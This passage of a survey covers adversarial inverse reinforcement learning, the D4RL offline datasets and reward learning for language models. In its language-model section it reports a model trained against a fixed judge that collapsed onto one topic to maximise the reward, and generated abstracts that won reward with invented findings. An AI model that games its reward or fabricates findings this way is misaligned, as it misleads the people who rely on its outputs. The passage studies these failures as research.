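Qureshi and colleagues argued that a state-only reward is too limited for most practical uses, since driving, walking and handling objects all involve actions that are undesirable or dangerous in themselves. Their method, EAIRL, lets the reward depend on the action and instead restricts the potential, replacing AIRL's free function h with empowerment, a measure of how much the agent's actions influence the next state. It also trains the policy to seek empowerment. With EAIRL, the damaged ant reached 81% of the true-reward score, about twice its score with state-only AIRL.

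That is a large improvement, but the theory behind it is weak. Write Φ for empowerment. If training reaches AIRL's optimum under deterministic dynamics, the learned reward must equal the advantage minus the empowerment terms, which works out as

r(s, a) + γ(V − Φ)(s′) − (V − Φ)(s)

This is the true reward plus a shaping term with potential V − Φ. The shaping vanishes only if empowerment matches the demonstrator's value function up to a constant, which there is no general reason to expect. For example, a goal in the corner of a maze has high value but leaves the agent few options. The experiment also changed both the potential and the policy's objective, so it does not show which change helped.

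In *oIRL* (2020), David Venuto, Doina Precup and colleagues kept the state-only restriction but split the policy into sub-policies and learned a separate reward for each. They reasoned that a complex task may combine several rewards. They reported better scores on a range of transfer tasks. However, the method must also estimate which sub-policy the demonstrator was following at each moment.

The economists' practice of fixing one action's reward in every state identifies action-dependent rewards more directly. Call the fixed action the anchor action a₀. In the maximum-entropy model the demonstrator's value function then satisfies

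V(s) = r(s, a₀) + γE[V(s′)] − log π(a₀|s)

where the average runs over the states that a₀ can lead to. Everything here except V is either known or estimable from the data, so the equation determines V. The demonstrator's choice probabilities then give Q for every other action, and subtracting the discounted future value leaves the reward.

Rawat and Rust describe how Lee and colleagues (2026) combined this idea with AIRL to study readers of serialised fiction. A reader can always stop, and the researchers set both the reward for stopping and the value of everything after it to 0. Suppose 10% of readers stop at the current episode and 20% will stop at the next. The current value is −log 0.1 = 2.30 and the next is −log 0.2 = 1.61. Reading on has Q = 2.30 + log 0.9 = 2.20, so with γ = 0.9 the reward for reading this episode is 2.20 − 0.9 × 1.61 = 0.75. Lee and colleagues used rewards learned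 this way to predict how readers would respond to different pricing, which is a form of reward transfer.

However, the anchor has to be right. If stopping is really worth 1, because readers have something else they enjoy, the reward for reading on becomes 0.85 and the observed choices are the same. Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, because the model can still represent any preferences. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous", because a model with the wrong anchor can fit the observed behaviour perfectly and still mispredict what people will do in a new environment. For transfer, their warning matters more than the good fit. Kang adds that the anchor completes AIRL exactly only under deterministic dynamics, which may be a problem for serial fiction, since readers have to guess what the next episode contains.

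There is still a good case for state-only rewards. Many goals concern an outcome, such as a bowl fetched or a block in its place, and it should not matter which motor command produced it. One can sometimes turn a penalty on actions into a penalty on states, for example by adding the energy just spent to the state description, although the larger set of states must then meet the linking condition. But Fu and colleagues' Theorem 5.2 is no argument against rewards that depend on the action, because it assumes that the true reward is state-only. Where the true reward penalises force, that reward transfers well, and the difficulty is learning it from behaviour.

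Demonstrations from a second environment can remove the ambiguity without this restriction. Rawat and Rust report that Cao and colleagues proved that a reward can be identified up to a constant by observing the same agent in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics. In the two-exit example, if the reward for going right were −9, the demonstrator would still go left after the exits are swapped. Seeing the demonstrator go right rules out that reward. Rawat and Rust also cite a 2022 proof by Rolland and colleagues that sufficiently varied training environments can guarantee transfer even when they do not identify the reward completely. This approach requires a second set of demonstrations from someone who wants the same thing as before and has already learned how to get it in the changed environment.

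## How have AIRL and D4RL been used since, and what do they offer alignment?

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Watching a trained policy shows what it does in the situations tested, but its aim is hard to read from the network's weights. With a separate reward function, researchers can check how it scores an event that has never happened, such as a robot knocking over a patient. If the score doesn't match what people want, they can correct the reward function before any agent acts on it. They can also train a new agent on the same reward when the environment changes or a better learning algorithm becomes available.

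Alignment researchers have mostly used AIRL as a baseline, although it was meant to learn a reward that would serve all of these purposes. Adam Gleave and colleagues included AIRL in *imitation* (2022), an open-source library that also contains GAIL, behavioural cloning and a method that learns from human comparisons. The library lets researchers run these methods on the same tasks without rebuilding each one from its paper.

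Gleave, Michael Dennis and colleagues also used AIRL as a test case in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). Comparing two rewards number by number can mislead, because they may differ only by shaping. Their measure, EPIC, first converts each reward R to a standard form:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

Here S and S′ are randomly drawn states, and A is a randomly drawn action. Any shaping term cancels out of C. Without a new training run, EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms and reports √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

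Gleave and colleagues tried this on a version of Fu's maze. AIRL's rewards were far from the true one, and agents trained on them did well in the original maze and badly in the altered one, even when the reward was state-only. Rewards learned from simulated comparisons were much closer to the true reward and transferred. Two earlier studies had found that state-only AIRL transferred well in such a maze, so its success seems to depend on details of training that the theory does not cover.

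### Rewards for language models

Most learned rewards for language models come from human comparisons. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a network learns a score R that predicts their choices:

P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / ( exp R(A) + exp R(B) )

If people prefer A to B nine times in ten, A should score log 9, or about 2.2, more than B. Comparisons don't require anyone to write a good answer, and they show what people dislike as well as what they like. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) says comparisons are popular largely because annotation scales up easily, and lists noisy labels, high costs and privacy among the drawbacks. For mathematics and code, developers often check the final answer automatically instead. AIRL-style methods need only examples of good work, which many fields have in large numbers.

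*AIRL-S* (Jin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) stayed closest to Fu's design. It treated each step of a written solution as an action, and the question plus the earlier steps as the state. Its discriminator and reward have the same form as AIRL's. The training set held 160,000 questions, mostly competition mathematics with some programming. The "demonstrations" were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's own solutions that reached the right answer. Jin, Zhou and colleagues then trained the same model on an equal mix of the discriminator's reward and a reward for correct final answers.

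Its average over eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming rose from 48.9% to 57.5%, about level with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. AIRL's contribution is easier to see on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The original model solved 72.0% of them. Training on correct answers alone raised this to 76.6%, training on the discriminator's reward alone to 79.4%, and training on both to 80.2%. The discriminator's reward also depended on an answer checker, because the discriminator learned from solutions the checker had selected.

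In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) learned a reward from expert reasoning without a separate answer checker. Their method, R-AIRL, trains a classifier to score reasoning token by token. The positive examples are the expert's solutions and any model solutions that reach the expert's answer. The negative examples are the model's other solutions and expert solutions with errors added. The table shows the percentage of test questions that three models answered correctly, using the version of R-AIRL that usually performed best, which scores only the end of each solution.

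| Test and model | Copying the expert | R-AIRL | Reward for correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K), Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 83.3 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 91.6 |
| Mixed subjects (MMLU-Pro), Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 53.5 |
| Mixed subjects (MMLU-Pro), Llama3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 48.4 |
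| Mixed subjects (MMLU-Pro), Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 57.1 |
| Medicine (MedReason), Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 69.2 |
| Medicine (MedReason), Llama3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 82.8 |
| Medicine (MedReason), Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 71.8 |

R-AIRL clearly beat copying in school mathematics, but elsewhere the differences were small and copying sometimes did better. Much of R-AIRL's performance also depends on agreement with the expert's answer. When Fanconi and colleagues removed it in a test with a smaller model, accuracy on school mathematics fell from 56% to 31%. If the expert is nearly always right, checking for agreement with the expert is close to checking for correctness.

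The study offers some evidence that people could inspect such a reward. Fanconi and colleagues put a single error into correct solutions and looked for the sharpest drop in the reward. With their best model, the drop fell within seven tokens of the error 86.1% of the time, 30.1 points above chance. The errors were swapped operators and altered numbers, similar to those in the classifier's training data, so the result is weaker evidence about subtler mistakes.

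A newer method does without an answer check altogether. Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, trained a judge to tell reference answers from a model's answers, and used the judge's probability D as the whole reward. The references contained no reasoning. With a large enough judge, the model multiplied four-digit numbers correctly 94.9% of the time, against 93.8% for a model rewarded for correct products and 0.5% for one trained to copy the answers. (A year earlier, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, had used a critic that compares the model's answer with an expert's, but by Bou and colleagues' account its accuracy stayed below that of training with a checker.)

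They then asked a model to write abstracts for medical grant proposals from the title alone. Biomedical researchers who saw a real abstract beside a generated one could not tell them apart, mistaking the real one for the fake 55% of the time. The generated abstracts cited preliminary findings that the model had to invent, since it had only the titles. The judge rewarded resemblance to funded proposals, so it could reward invented findings that looked real.

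| | AIRL | AIRL-S | R-AIRL | Bou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's own probability in the discriminator | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Reward | log D − log(1 − D) | log D − log(1 − D) | log D − log(1 − D) | D |
| Reward separated from shaping | Yes | No | No | No |
| Use of final answers | None | Automatic check | Agreement with expert | None |
| Reward reused on | Changed environment | Other models' answers | Other models' answers and other subjects | Not tested |

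None of the three keeps the part of AIRL that was meant to make rewards transfer. That part would not have helped much with text, because Fu's linking condition fails almost everywhere. Each partial answer has exactly one predecessor, the same text without its last step. For any state-only reward g, some potential h makes the score fit the demonstrations. Setting h to 0 for finished answers would determine each answer's total reward, up to a constant for each question, but not how that total is divided among the steps.

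The dynamics of writing don't change either, since adding a word always produces the old text plus that word. Transfer here means new questions and new models. Jin and colleagues raised a weaker model's MATH500 score from 28.6% to 46.6% by using their finished reward to choose among 64 of its answers. The best of three rival reward models reached 44.2%, so most of the gain came from having 64 answers to choose from. Fanconi and colleagues applied rewards learned from one pairing of model and subject to answers from another, and every combination beat a random choice by 1.9 to 13.0 points.

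Choosing among existing answers is an easy test for a reward, because the model that wrote them was not trained to maximize it. None of the three studies reports the harder test that Fu set, which is to train a new agent on the finished reward. An experiment by Bou and colleagues suggests what could go wrong. They trained a model to write biomedical abstracts that a fixed judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, would classify as real. The reward rose steadily, but 125 of the final 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. A judge that kept training alongside the model prevented this collapse, but a reward that must keep changing with the agent is harder to inspect in advance or reuse with another agent.

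### When behaviour does not reveal the aim

All of these methods assume some link between what people want and what they do. The most serious objection to inferring goals from behaviour concerns this assumption, and Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann made it in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). Suppose someone chooses a biscuit over an apple nine times in ten. Under the maximum-entropy model, the biscuit is worth 2.2 more to that person than the apple. Under a model in which people tend to pick what they like least, the apple is worth 2.2 more. Under a model of pure habit, the person has no preference. All three models predict the same choices, so more observations cannot show which is right. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that preferring the simplest explanation does not help either, because absurd explanations like these are among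 the simplest. Inferring what people want therefore also requires an assumption about how they fail to get it.

Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate asked how wrong that assumption can be before the inferred reward is wrong too. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), they showed that the maximum-entropy model is robust to a mistake about how consistently people choose, which only rescales the reward, but not to a mistake about the discount factor or the dynamics.

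AIRL is exposed to this problem. Suppose the demonstrator discounts by γ and the researcher assumes γ′. Under AIRL's own conditions, fitting g and h to the demonstrator's advantages then gives

g(s) = r(s) + (γ/γ′ − 1)V(s) + constant

V depends on the training environment, so the learned reward does too. Suppose the agent with two exits from earlier can also wait at the start or enter a side room that gives a reward of 0.5 per step. If γ is 0.9 but the researcher assumes 0.5, the learned reward is 9 at the goal, 7.6 at the start, 4.5 in the side room and 0 in the dead end. If someone later closes off the goal, an agent trained on this reward will wait at the start, where the true reward is 0, instead of entering the side room.

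An imperfect assumption can still be useful, and researchers can test it by checking its predictions in new situations. Barnes and colleagues (2024) inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, in what Rawat and Rust believe is the largest published application of IRL. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. Drivers surely do not choose routes exactly as the model assumes, but they make the trips often and soon find out how long each one takes, so their choices are a fairly good guide to what they want. That is less true of rare decisions or ones whose effects take years to appear. Researchers can also combine behaviour with other evidence, such as comparisons, though the formula for comparisons also assumes something about how people's judgements reflect their aims.

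AIRL addresses a narrower part of the problem. It assumes a model of how the demonstrator's choices follow from a reward, then tries to recover the reward that doesn't depend on the training environment. It can't detect whether the demonstrator was mistaken, weak-willed or short-sighted.

### D4RL's deliberately flawed data

D4RL addresses a different problem. Even with the right reward, an agent usually has to learn by trial and error, which Fu considered too dangerous in driving and medicine. Researchers had mostly tested offline methods on data recorded from other reinforcement learning agents during training, and this data looks little like hospital or car fleet records.

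Fu and colleagues therefore built over 40 tasks in 7 domains: mazes for a rolling ball, mazes for a four-legged robot, running robots, a robotic hand, a kitchen, motorway traffic and simulated driving. Each task comes with a fixed dataset, and many of the datasets have flaws that real records have:

- *Narrow data* cover only a few ways of doing the task, as a small set of human demonstrations does.
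- *Undirected data* come from an agent that was doing something else. In the ball mazes, the recorded ball travels between random points, and the learner has to combine pieces of those trips into a route to a fixed goal.
- *Suboptimal data* come from poorly trained or even random agents.
- *Data from policies the learner cannot represent* come from people or planning programs that use information the learner doesn't have, such as a memory of earlier steps.

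On most D4RL tasks, a score of 0 matches a random agent and 100 matches an expert. Fu and colleagues found that methods which did well on recordings of partly trained agents often did badly on other kinds of data. The running robot and maze tasks have become standard tests for new offline methods. The Farama Foundation, a non-profit that maintains open-source reinforcement learning software, has taken over D4RL and offers versions of the datasets through its library Minari.

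### Good scores from wrong rewards

D4RL's datasets include the true reward for every step, so researchers can hide it and test whether a method recovers it. Shin, Dragan and Brown began by checking whether the reward mattered in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023). They replaced every reward in a dataset with the dataset's average reward, or with zero, and trained agents as usual. The table gives some of their results for the AWR algorithm, in raw scores averaged over three runs.

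| Task | True reward | Average reward everywhere | Zero everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-quality data | 1152.1 | 1192.8 | 963.6 |
| Half-Cheetah, medium-quality data | 4096.0 | 3984.4 | 3898.3 |
| Half-Cheetah, expert data | 467.8 | 511.1 | 493.1 |
| Traffic merging, random data | 160.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 |
| Ball in medium maze | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 |

In 12 of 17 tasks, the uninformative rewards lowered performance by less than 20% of the range between the best and worst results. Shin and colleagues attributed this to many offline algorithms being similar to behavioural cloning, and proved that AWR becomes cloning when every reward is zero. The Half-Cheetah results on expert data should be read with caution, because even with the true reward the algorithm did far worse on that data than on medium-quality data.

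Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found a stronger effect that cloning cannot explain. They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms, using rewards that were zero, random or the negative of the true reward. On several datasets for Hopper, a one-legged robot that should move forward without falling, agents trained on these rewards did much better than the recorded behaviour and a cloned policy. Some beat agents trained on the true reward.

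They attribute this to both the algorithms and the data. Offline algorithms are usually pessimistic: they assume the worst about situations the data do not cover. Recordings of Hopper stop when it falls, so whatever follows a fall is unknown. Suppose γ is 0.9, the algorithm counts every unknown step as −1, and the reversed reward gives −0.5 for each step of good hopping. Hopping for ever is then worth −5, and falling at once is worth about −10, so the agent stays up even though its reward penalises hopping. Li and colleagues proved that sufficiently pessimistic algorithms behave as if they were maximising the given reward while staying within the data. The reward therefore hardly matters if every way of staying within the data is also good behaviour.

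The effect disappears when the data include bad ways to survive. Every Half-Cheetah recording lasts 1,000 steps however badly the robot runs, and agents trained on these recordings with wrong rewards mostly did no better than the recorded behaviour. On Hopper data from many different policies, agents with wrong rewards also did worse than agents with the true one. More varied data can therefore make an agent more dependent on the right reward.

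On many D4RL tasks, a high score is weak evidence that a learned reward is right. Li and colleagues proposed training with wrong rewards as a routine control. They also proposed a measure of how far the data alone lead to good behaviour. It is the best achievable score divided by the gap between that score and the lowest score from a wrong reward. If the best score is 100, the measure is 5 when the lowest score is 80 and 1.25 when it is 20.

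Shin and colleagues instead picked out the tasks where the reward matters and designed new ones. In a pilot study with six people, they learned a reward for the medium maze from human comparisons of recorded movements. The resulting agent scored 122.6, close to the 134.6 with the true reward and far above the 34.5 with every reward set to zero. Their method also taught the ball to circle an open maze anticlockwise, although no recording contained a full circuit.

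The same pessimism may be useful for safety. When Li and colleagues deleted every unsafe step from a set of safety benchmarks, two ordinary offline algorithms roughly matched the best specialised methods, though they still behaved unsafely on some tasks. This protection comes from the choice of data and can also work against the user. Li and colleagues warned that correcting the rewards may not correct the agent if the data contain a social bias or mostly show behaviour the user does not want.
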